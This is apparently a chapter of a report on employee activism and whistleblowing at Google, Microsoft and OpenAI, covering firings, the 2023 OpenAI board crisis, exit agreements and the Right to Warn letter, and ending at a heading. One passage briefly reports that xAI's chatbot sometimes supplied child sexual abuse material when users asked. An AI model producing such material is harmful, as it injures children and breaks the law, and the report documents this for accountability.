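In November 2019, Google fired four engineers: Laurence Berland, Paul Duke, Rebecca Rivers and Sophie Waldman. Duke, Rivers and Waldman had organised colleagues against working for US Customs and Border Protection, and had found signs in internal documents that Google wanted contracts with the agency. Berland had been looking into Google's use of IRI Consultants, a firm that advises employers on resisting unions. Soon afterwards Google fired a fifth engineer, Kathryn Spiers, who had written a pop-up message to inform colleagues visiting IRI's website that they had a right to organise.

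Google said the first four had repeatedly broken its data security policies, which barred employees from searching for certain "need to know" documents. It said Spiers had abused her access to internal tools. The workers said Google had fired them for organising.

The employees did not dispute all of the facts. Berland testified that he had signed up for alerts about changes to some colleagues' calendars (Eidelson, 2021, *Google settles with employee who said he was fired over activism*). He said he wanted to know the consultants' role in the company's censorship of internal criticism. Google said in a blog post that this kind of tracking had caused colleagues "a lot of stress". Duke said that staff had protested against the document policy when Google introduced it, because they could see how managers might use it against people they disliked. Both sides could be partly right, since a company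 can have a sensible rule and enforce it only against employees it considers troublemakers.

In December 2020 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces labour law in most private companies, issued a complaint over the firing of Berland and Spiers. A complaint is closer to a criminal charge than a verdict, though headlines reported that the agency had found the dismissals illegal. The board's officials had rejected the other three workers' claims under President Trump, but reversed that decision after President Biden replaced the board's general counsel.

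Berland settled privately in July 2021, and a trial on the remaining claims began the next month. A judge ordered Google to hand over documents about its work with IRI that Google had called legally privileged. The documents concerned Project Vivian, an anti-union campaign that ran from 2018 to 2020. Google's director of employment law had written that one of the campaign's aims was to convince employees "that unions suck".

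Google settled with the other workers in March 2022. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* reported that none of the dismissed workers got their jobs back and that the IRI documents would stay private. Google said it was glad to avoid years of legal proceedings and stood by its security policies. Spiers, who had wanted her job back, thought the settlement was about as good as the board could deliver. She also said Google could fire anyone if it was willing to fight in court.

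### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. If ten engineers jointly ask for better pay for the contractors on their team, their employer may not punish them for it. The Act also protects them when they complain together about hours, safety or how managers treat them.

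If the same ten engineers ask the company to stop selling software to a border agency, their case is much weaker. They are still acting together, but the change they want would affect the customer rather than their own pay and conditions. At the trial, a lawyer for Google argued that employees had no right to protest against the company's clients.

The workers' best reply is that the choice of customer is a working condition because it determines what engineers have to build. In Eastex v. NLRB (1978), the Supreme Court held that employees may campaign on wider political questions that affect them as employees, unless the connection to their work is too remote. Nicholas Anway, a Harvard law student who reviewed this period for the blog OnLabor, notes that the labour board's acting general counsel said Google had "arguably violated" the law by firing three employees over the border agency.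 Because of the settlement, no judge decided the question.

The Google case was also a poor test of whether the law protects protests about an employer's customers. According to *NLRB Files Complaint Against Google for Illegally Spying On, Firing Employees* (Teachout, 2020), the workers had protested about the treatment of contractors and the hiring of IRI as well as the border agency. Complaints about contractors and union-busting have a much stronger claim to legal protection, so a ruling for the workers might have left the question about customers open.

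Employees with a protected aim can still lose protection because of how they pursue it. An employer can usually punish people for occupying an office or breaking a security rule, provided it treats everyone who does so alike. The National Labor Relations Act does not cover supervisors, and its penalties are small. The board that enforces it can order a company to reinstate a worker with back pay but cannot impose punitive damages, and appeals can take years. The board normally subtracts whatever the worker earned elsewhere in the meantime, so a company owes little to an engineer whose scarce skills quickly lead to another well-paid job.

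### Timnit Gebru and the Alphabet Workers Union

Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on AI ethics, left the company in December 2020 after managers told her to withdraw a new paper or take her name off it. The paper covered the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru had also co-written the 2018 study of face-analysis software that prompted much of the criticism of Amazon's Rekognition.

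Gebru said Google fired her for refusing. Google said she had resigned, because it had declined to meet the conditions for staying that she had emailed. The emails support part of each account. She had said she would work out a leaving date if Google did not meet her conditions, but Google ended her employment at once. Google's head of AI told staff the paper ignored relevant research. Thousands of technology workers and supporters signed a letter in her defence, but she did not return.

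Her job was to study harms, and Google controlled whether she could publish what she found. The paper relied mostly on published research, so her warning was not hidden as a confidential test result would be. But the dispute showed other researchers that a company could approve of work on AI's risks in general and still object to a paper about its own products. Labour law probably gave her little protection because she managed other people.

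A month later, employees announced the Alphabet Workers Union, affiliated with the Communications Workers of America. It was a minority union, whose members join voluntarily and pay dues but cannot negotiate a collective agreement (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025, *The Future of Tech Labor*). Under US law, an employer normally has to negotiate with a union only if a majority of the workplace supports it, and the new union did not try to win a majority across Google.

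This gave activists an organisation that would outlast any individual's dismissal, but Google could ignore it. In March 2021, the Communications Workers of America stopped paying for the fired engineers' own lawyer, saying that the labour board's attorneys could handle the case. The engineers felt let down by the union and pointed out that they had pursued the most damaging subpoenas without it. The union said it was still litigating to establish that political and social advocacy deserves legal protection.

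Sum and her co-authors interviewed 44 people who had organised technology workers in the United States, and report that retaliation has become more common. Three of the four authors had worked on union campaigns, so they were not neutral. They also point out that engineers with scarce skills can still be vulnerable, because many hold H-1B visas, which tie their right to stay in the country to their employer. Unlike citizens, visa holders who are fired may have to leave before they can find another job.

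### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Employees at both companies objected, and the No Tech for Apartheid campaign brought them together with outside activists. On 16 April 2024 protesters held sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California.

Google dismissed about 50 people, according to a Guardian report that Abdalla cites. The company said protesters had obstructed colleagues' work and kept them out of its facilities. The campaign said some of those fired had taken no part in the sit-ins. Google had fired nobody for signing the Maven petition six years earlier, but a sit-in is much more disruptive than a petition, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates how much Google's attitude had hardened.

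Abdalla also reports that companies have accepted contract clauses that prevent them from cancelling because of worker pressure. Governments had good reason to want such clauses after employee protests led Google to let its Maven contract expire. When Israel announced Nimbus, a finance ministry lawyer said its terms would not let the companies shut off services in response to a boycott or refuse to serve particular parts of the government.

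A clause like this weakens the staff's bargaining position. A company might otherwise drop a contract if protests threatened to cost it more than the contract was worth. Under the clause, dropping the contract would also mean paying damages and harming the company's reputation with other governments. Managers can truthfully say they are not free to agree to the protesters' demands, which makes further protest seem pointless.

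The clause cannot make an engineer stay or work on the project, and it does not oblige a company to renew the contract. Google's concession over Maven was a decision not to renew. But the longer a contract runs, the longer employees have to keep a campaign going before renewal comes up.

### Microsoft and the Israeli military in 2025

Microsoft, which was not part of Nimbus, sold the Israeli military storage and AI services through Azure, its cloud platform. No Azure for Apartheid, a group of current and former employees, demanded that the company end all ties to the military. In April 2025 protesters disrupted Microsoft's 50th-anniversary event, and Wccftech reports that the company fired those who spoke up.

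On 15 May Microsoft (2025) published the findings of an internal review and a review by an outside firm. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers. Later that month an engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella. In July, 60 investors asked for a review of how the company monitored misuse. They held $80 million of shares in a company valued at more than $3 trillion.

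On 6 August, +972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call. It drew on leaked internal Microsoft documents and 11 sources at the company and in Israeli intelligence. It reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic surveillance agency, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, but did not show how much belonged to the unit. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes. Microsoft said it had not known of any surveillance of civilians and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity.

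Nine days later the company hired the law firm Covington & Burling to carry out a new review, saying that the article contained "additional and precise allegations". It also said that its standard terms prohibited storing data from mass surveillance of civilians.

Protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, and on 26 August they occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Police arrested seven people, two of them employees. Microsoft fired both, and Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that it also fired two employees who had joined the encampment. The company cited "serious breaches" of its policies, a "break-in at the executive offices" and safety concerns. The protesters told TechCentral they were there because Microsoft was still supplying Israel with tools for genocide.

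On 25 September Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. The reviewers had not looked at the military's data, but Microsoft's business records supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including its account of storage in the Netherlands.

### What the documents added to the protests

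No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that Microsoft's decision to block Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance came less than a month after the group's sit-in at Smith's office. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's report, attributes the decision directly to the Guardian's investigation. Both the group and the Guardian had an interest in taking the credit, but the Guardian's claim is better supported, because Microsoft opened its new review 11 days before the sit-in and cited the Guardian's article as the reason in its announcement.

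The protesters had been asking Microsoft to judge a war, which it did not want to do. The investigation alleged that a particular customer was breaking Microsoft's existing rules, so managers could act without agreeing with the protesters about Israel. It also gave reviewers something specific to look for. The company's accounts should show whether a particular ministry is renting a lot of storage in the Netherlands, but it is very hard to use them to check a claim like "Microsoft is helping to kill Palestinians."

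Leaked documents alone might not have been enough, because they showed how much data the military was storing but not exactly what it was. The clearest evidence of what it contained came from Israeli intelligence officers. Smith acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not get without breaking its privacy promises to customers. An employee who reported the storage figures internally would also have been unable to show exactly what the data was.

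Microsoft's headquarters may not have known much about the arrangement. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) describes reports in the Israeli press that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in 2026. If those reports are right, asking dozens of employees in the spring of 2025 was a poor way to learn about that use, because the people who knew most had reasons to keep quiet.

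The protests probably still helped. They had made the subject embarrassing before the documents appeared, and without that pressure the company might have answered the article with another denial. They may also have encouraged the leak, although this is a guess.

The practical effect was limited. Unit 8200 seems to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Most of Microsoft's business with the Israeli military continued. JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office’s defense ties* cites a May 2026 report that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google and that the ministry would probably renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. The digital rights group EFF also wrote to Google and Amazon about their work for Israel, but neither gave a substantive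 answer.

Microsoft finished its outside review in 2026 and announced stricter checks on deals with security agencies and a new anonymous channel for reporting concerns. Nobody examined what the military had stored. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that organisers were still calling on the company to cut its ties in August 2026, a year after the encampment.

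### Counting the protests

The main public record for judging whether dismissals and new rules reduced employee protest is the archive of Collective Action in Tech, a project that supports worker organising. Boag and colleagues also used the project's data. The archive lists 506 actions between 1969 and 2022, including some by warehouse and delivery workers. More than 100 took place in 2019, about nine times as many as in 2017. Anway reports nearly 70 in 2021, compared with one in 2012.

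Activism was far more common in 2021 than a decade earlier but seems to have passed its peak. The pandemic could explain the fall just as well as retaliation. The count for 2012 is probably too low because old protests are harder to find. The archive cannot show what happened after the dismissals of 2024 and 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022), a directory entry updated in 2026, lists the archive as discontinued.

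Abdalla's count of 153 actions at Google and Microsoft runs later, to March 2025. His search returned 11,859 articles, from which he and a colleague picked out 1,201 by title. They read these in full and kept 154. Anonymous leaks and quiet internal protests, such as petitions, each made up 22 percent of the actions, and lawsuits 16 percent. There were eight disruptive protests at work and only one strike. (The counts by type add up to 175, presumably because some actions were of more than one type.)

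Reported actions also peaked in the late 2010s in Abdalla's data. He suggests that they fell afterward because companies cracked down or because newspapers lost interest, but he cannot tell from his data which explanation is right. Only about 40 percent of the actions also appear in the Collective Action in Tech archive, so each source is probably missing many.

### How activists rate their own tactics

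Abdalla also asked current and recent employees of the two companies, all of whom had taken part in protests, to compare 37 possible actions. He showed them four at a time and asked which would have the most impact and which the least, then did the same for risk to the worker. An action's score is the share of times people chose it as highest minus the share of times they chose it as lowest, so it runs from −1 to 1. Some of the results were:

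| Action | Perceived risk | Perceived impact |
|---|---|---|
| Forming a union | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Striking | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Disruptive protest at work | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Leaking publicly | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Resigning in public protest | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Leaking anonymously | −0.36 | 0.25 |
| Petitions and other quiet internal protest | 0.10 | −0.20 |
| Reporting to a regulator | −0.38 | −0.30 |
| Going to human resources | −0.03 | −0.58 |
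| Resigning quietly | −0.05 | −0.75 |

Across all 37 actions, the rank correlation between perceived risk and perceived impact was 0.58. A value of 1 would mean that the raters ranked the actions in the same order for risk and for impact. The correlation is fairly strong but has exceptions, such as anonymous leaking, which the raters considered quite effective and relatively safe. For immediate impact, the correlation rose to 0.65. The raters thought unions, for example, were powerful in the long run but had little immediate effect.

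These figures measure what activists believe, and Abdalla did not compare them with what the tactics had achieved. Only five people completed the full set of comparisons. Their rankings were very consistent, but people who have been through the same few campaigns can easily share the same mistakes. They may also infer impact from risk, reasoning that managers only punish what worries them. The raters placed petitions below the middle for impact, although the Maven petition is the best-known success in the industry. They could be right about petitions now that managers are used to them. Testing this would require comparing similar disputes in which employees used different tactics, and there may be too few.

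### The argument over a radical flank

Abdalla concludes that technology workers need a radical flank, a faction with bolder demands or tactics than the rest of the movement. He thinks companies have learned to withstand moderate protest, and that radicals could make moderates look reasonable to deal with. In his main example, Martin Luther King could warn that if non-violent protest failed, Black Americans would turn to leaders such as Malcolm X. A radical flank does not have to be violent, but Abdalla's list of actions includes sabotage and violence, and he refuses to rule them out in principle.

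Abdalla acknowledges that the research on radical flanks is mixed. One study found that they increased support for moderates. Another found that violent flanks brought more repression but did not necessarily stop a movement from making progress. Abdalla accepts that a flank can go too far and discredit everyone in the movement. He also notes that much of this research comes from democracies, whereas companies are not democratic.

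He uses the last point to answer critics who call radical tactics undemocratic, but it also weakens his case. Google could dismiss about 50 people within days, whereas a government facing a radical movement cannot dismiss its citizens. Some of the research measures public sympathy for the moderates, which may not matter much to a company whose customer is an army. The customers are often elected governments, so a few employees who disable a service overrule voters as well as managers. They also affect any hospitals or schools that depend on the same systems. Sabotage and violence are also crimes and can hurt people outside the dispute.

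Radical tactics could also make it harder for other employees to speak up. Google's limits on internal documents applied to everyone, including people who had never protested. If an AI company responded to sabotage by letting only a few staff see its safety evaluations, fewer people could notice a dangerous result.

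## 2023 and 2024: OpenAI staff restore a chief executive and contest secrecy agreements

In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, threatened to quit unless the board brought back their chief executive, and the board gave way within two days. Google and Microsoft, by contrast, could usually outlast a protest by a few percent of their staff. Restoring a chief executive is an unusual cause for employee activism, though people at OpenAI had also been arguing about whether the company was developing AI safely. Six months later, a few former employees challenged the contracts that stopped people from criticising OpenAI after they left.

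### Five days in November

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit. When it created a for-profit company in 2019 to attract investors, it left the non-profit's board in charge. Investors and employees had to accept that OpenAI's founding charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake, according to Fortune (2023).

In November 2023 OpenAI's board consisted of three employees, Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist), and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November Sutskever and the outsiders dismissed Altman. They accused him of failing to be "consistently candid in his communications" with the board (Fox Business, *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*). Brockman quit that evening. Employees learned of the dismissal from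 the public announcement, and Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, learned of it one minute earlier, according to Fortune (2023).

Over the weekend, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, in his place. Early on Monday, Nadella (2023) announced in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

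That morning more than 500 OpenAI employees signed a letter to the board. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They demanded that all the directors resign, that two new independent directors replace them, and that Altman and Brockman return, and said they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Sutskever also signed, three days after helping to dismiss Altman.

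Mira Murati, the chief technology officer who had briefly been interim chief executive, did the same. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which she and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said the executive team would otherwise quit.

Altman was chief executive again by 22 November. In messages to staff on his return, he and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, named a new board of three: Taylor as chair, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

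The directors had won some concessions. D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, and Altman agreed to an outside review of what had happened. In March 2024 the reviewers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI did not release a written report.

### Why the threat to leave was credible

The signatories wrote only that they "may choose to resign", but they said Microsoft had assured them that it had positions for everyone. At the trial of a lawsuit against OpenAI in 2026, Nadella testified that Microsoft had prepared plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) named Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, among others recruiting OpenAI staff.

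Microsoft's offer was especially useful because it let OpenAI's employees leave together. They could have kept their colleagues and projects, unlike the Google engineers who resigned over Project Maven. They would also have had the same boss, at a company that already had broad rights to use OpenAI's technology.

Employees also had a financial reason to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The investors had not yet sent the money, and Fortune (2023) thought the deal would almost certainly fail without Altman. Unsold shares normally discourage employees from leaving, but Altman's dismissal had already put this sale in doubt. Staying quietly at work would not have protected it, while getting him back might have.

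Many signatories may have been bluffing. According to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider report, most had no real interest in working for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. Microsoft had verbally agreed to match their pay, but they doubted that it would replace their equity. The account is plausible, though people who say afterwards that they were bluffing may be playing down how close they came to leaving. The directors' decision to give way could still have been rational, because if only a fifth of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost about 150 people in a week, probably including many of those with the best offers elsewhere.

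The count also exaggerates how strongly employees felt. In the threshold model, people join a protest once enough others have made it safe. At OpenAI, not signing eventually became riskier than signing, because if Altman returned, he could easily find out which 23 people had not signed. Best of AI's summary says employees felt pressure to sign, and Toner later said that many had feared retaliation if they did not support him. Nobody knows how many would have supported the letter in a secret ballot.

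### What the signatories knew

Most signatories had little idea why the board had acted, and on the Monday the directors had still not clearly stated their reasons. Some employees did connect the dismissal with safety. Victor, Palazzolo and colleagues reported in *Before OpenAI Ousted Altman, Employees Disagreed Over AI ‘Safety’* that these employees had arguments about safety in mind when Sutskever took questions at a staff meeting after the announcement.

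Toner gave a fuller explanation in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board, including his ownership of OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman has said he did not benefit from the fund.

More evidence emerged when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its original purpose. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Sutskever's testimony that he had written a memo to the board in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that the memo was 52 pages long and that he had spent a year collecting the evidence. Toner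 testified that the board had no single reason for the dismissal but had seen a pattern of behavior related to Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman denied being dishonest.

Sutskever was a whistleblower under the wider definition, which includes internal reports. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. This secrecy may have protected the investigation, but it left employees unable to judge the case against Altman when the directors acted on it.

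That case had weaknesses. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a colleague's opinion on the safety review of the GPT-4 Turbo model. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had learned from the experience the importance of first-hand knowledge in such matters, and that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

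Employees might not have sided with the board even if they had seen everything, since Murati and Sutskever, two of the people who knew most, both signed the letter. Murati testified that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The trial did not settle whether the accusations against Altman were true, because the jury found in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late.

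### A board meant to put the mission first

In the terms Zald and Berger proposed in 1978, Altman's dismissal was a coup by a small group near the top, and the employees' response was a mass movement that reversed it. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, and OpenAI had put a non-profit board in control so that it could make decisions that cost investors money. But the company depended on employees whom the board could not stop from leaving, and both they and the investors pressed for Altman's return.

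The employees also appealed to the mission. In their letter, quoted in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they accused the directors of lacking "competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". They were also angry that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever attributed that remark to Toner. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but that it definitely was not true in November 2023.

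Toner's position makes sense for a charity whose purpose is to make AI benefit everyone. If its directors believe the company they control is likely to build something dangerous, closing it could be the right decision. The best argument against closing OpenAI that week was that the work would have continued at Microsoft, which had ordinary shareholders and no non-profit board above it, though this was largely because OpenAI's employees were threatening to move there.

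It is impossible to say how much the employees acted for the mission and how much for money. An employee could have signed the letter out of concern for safe AI alone or for the share sale alone, but most probably cared about both. Some may also have liked Altman, or thought the directors had treated him unfairly by dismissing him without giving reasons.

The campaign did well on the four tests of success. The board promised to bring Altman back and did so, and he was still running the company in 2026. Whether his return made AI safer or more dangerous depends on what the old board would have done next, which nobody knows.

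### Exit agreements and vested equity

In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had jointly led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. VentureBeat reported that their departures added to concern about the company's safety practices. On 17 May, Vox reported on the secrecy agreements OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign.

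OpenAI paid its employees partly in equity, which they could sell only when the company arranged a sale. It asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company. If they refused, they could lose their vested equity, meaning equity they had already earned the right to keep. Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them from revealing that it existed.

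Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for a promise like this. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned, which for some was most of what they owned. They also had to decide alone, because employees usually leave one at a time and the secrecy clause stopped those who had signed from warning the next person.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, put the vested equity he risked at nearly $2 million. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who raise concerns, says this was 85 percent of his family's net worth. Losing it would have left the family with about $350,000, by those figures. Because he had not signed, he could talk about the terms when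 journalists asked.

The day after the Vox report, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from their non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides.

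OpenAI's statement that it had never taken back equity may well be true, but the threat could still have worked, because former employees who signed gave the company no reason to carry it out. AIWI repeats a claim from a post on the forum LessWrong that the agreements had bound more than 500 people and that only five had publicly confirmed their release. The count of five doesn't show how many remain bound, since people OpenAI released would have no particular reason to announce it.

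Sayidali and her co-authors, who want Congress to pass stronger protections, credit media coverage for the retreat and say the law did little to help Kokotajlo. The coverage probably worked so quickly because the issue affected everyone still at OpenAI. Even an engineer with no interest in AI safety would want to know whether the company could cancel her equity when she left. Employees had also just shown that they could threaten to leave together, and OpenAI lost very little by giving up a power it said it had never used.

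### A Right to Warn

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after this retreat, Kokotajlo and 12 others published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Time, 11 of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign under his own name. Three well-known AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

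The signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. It will give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
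3. It will support open criticism, and let employees raise concerns with the public as well as those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Suppose a company cuts the time for testing a model from three months to one week, and a tester thinks this is reckless. If no law requires the tests and the company never told anyone it would spend three months on them, she has no violation to report.

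Sayidali and her co-authors point out that a federal law protects only government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They name New York as the exception among the states. Legislators later wrote bills and statutes to close the gap, although AIWI says the direct effect of Kokotajlo's case on this legislation is unknown.

OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for employees. It had also just set up a safety committee that included many of its own directors. Neither the hotline nor the committee meets the second principle, which also requires a route to regulators and outside experts.

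The fourth principle was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that publishing a frontier company's confidential information could be dangerous, and that the letter would leave safety staff to decide for themselves what to disclose. The objection is serious because the most convincing proof that a safeguard fails may be a description of how to defeat it, which would also help people misuse the model.

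The signatories had partly anticipated this. They accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. A company could therefore make most public disclosures unnecessary by building a channel that employees trusted. But the signatories did not explain who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. An employee who is wrong about a risk may sincerely think the process failed because the board rejected her warning, even if the board considered it carefully.

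That month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, gave an account of his dismissal. He said he had refused to sign the November letter and had later sent the board a memo about what he saw as the company's poor security. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, then looked for a reason to dismiss him and accused him of leaking information. He maintained that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential. This is only his side of the dispute, but if it is accurate, even reporting a concern directly to the board was risky without protection from retaliation.

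### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The letter's signatories asked for voluntary promises, but other OpenAI insiders used existing law. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that they had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A federal rule bars companies from obstructing people who want to tell the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and a confidentiality agreement can count as obstruction.

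The complainants alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also said employees had to give up their right to a whistleblower's reward, which can be 10 to 30 percent of what the SEC collects in a large case. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit process.

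The SEC's lawyers could check these allegations by reading the agreements, without judging whether OpenAI's technology was dangerous. But the rule protects only reports about violations of securities law, so even if the SEC had upheld every allegation, employees who reported dangers that broke no law would still have lacked its protection.

### Why 747 people won more than 13

In November 2023 the employees wanted one decision that the board could make immediately, and they could stop the company's work if the board refused. Most of the named people who spoke out in 2024 had already left OpenAI, so they had no work to withhold. They used publicity to get OpenAI to end its threat against vested equity, a change that nearly all their former colleagues also wanted.

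The other principles in the right-to-warn letter had no such obvious group of supporters. Letting staff take concerns to outsiders would reduce a company's control over its information, and employees who never expected to report a danger would lose nothing if the company refused. Employees who feared that a damaging disclosure would lower the value of their shares might even have preferred the existing rules.

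The events of November also made it harder to trust the board with a warning. Sutskever and Murati had brought their concerns to the directors, who acted on them, and within a week three of the four who had voted to dismiss Altman were off the board. The right-to-warn signatories wrote that they did not think "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could overcome the companies' financial incentives. They wanted employees to be able to take concerns to regulators and independent experts without relying on directors whom other staff could force out.

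## 2025 and early 2026: insiders disclose what companies' own safety tests show

In 2024 OpenAI publicly promised to test its models for safety before release, internally and with outside experts. In 2025 some employees and outside testers began telling journalists, mostly anonymously, how long those tests took and what they left out, details the public could not see.

### What an insider can do with safety information

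Insiders who have seen a company's safety work can compare it with the company's public promises. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that without such insiders, the public and regulators probably have no way to find out whether AI companies follow the voluntary standards they announce. Many AI workers don't know either. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures there were "very siloed", and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

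Insiders can also warn earlier, because a company may use a new model internally long before it goes on sale. Transformer notes that catastrophic risks could emerge in that period, when outsiders have nothing to test or protest against.

Insiders can also give regulators something specific to investigate. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* describes a September 2025 report in which more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said that users had asked its chatbot for child sexual abuse material and had sometimes got it. In 2024, xAI had filed no reports with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for reports of such material, while other companies had filed 67,000 AI-related reports. Officials can check those figures with the centre.

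### Evidence against numbers

If eight employees know that a model failed a safety test and one of them tells a journalist, the company has a one-in-eight chance of guessing the source without other clues. The source also could not have asked colleagues to sign a petition first without revealing the result to people who had no permission to see it. Google's staff faced neither problem with Project Maven once the contract was public, because thousands of them could oppose it and signing revealed only their opinion.

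The fewer people know a piece of safety information, the more a dissenter can change what outsiders believe by disclosing it. But fewer people can then vouch for it, and the company can more easily identify who disclosed it.

Persuading others to talk to a journalist makes it more likely that a manager will guess a source correctly. If k of the n people who know a fact talk, a manager who suspects one of the n at random has a k/n chance of being right, which is one half with four sources out of eight. But four accounts are more convincing than one, and a company would find it harder to explain dismissing four safety researchers.

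Detail can similarly make a source easier to identify and a story more convincing. Suppose the article also quotes an internal message that went to 40 people, only two of whom knew about the failed test. The quotation narrows the list of suspects from eight to two, but it may also be what convinces readers that the story is true.

These calculations assume that the company suspects everyone equally. In practice, it would probably first suspect whoever had already complained. Since most people report internally first, many have lost much of their anonymity before they contact a journalist.

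The source may also have to withhold her best evidence because it would help people misuse the model or because it contains trade secrets. Transformer says executives rightly fear that staff will release such secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

### Frances Haugen and Shane Jones

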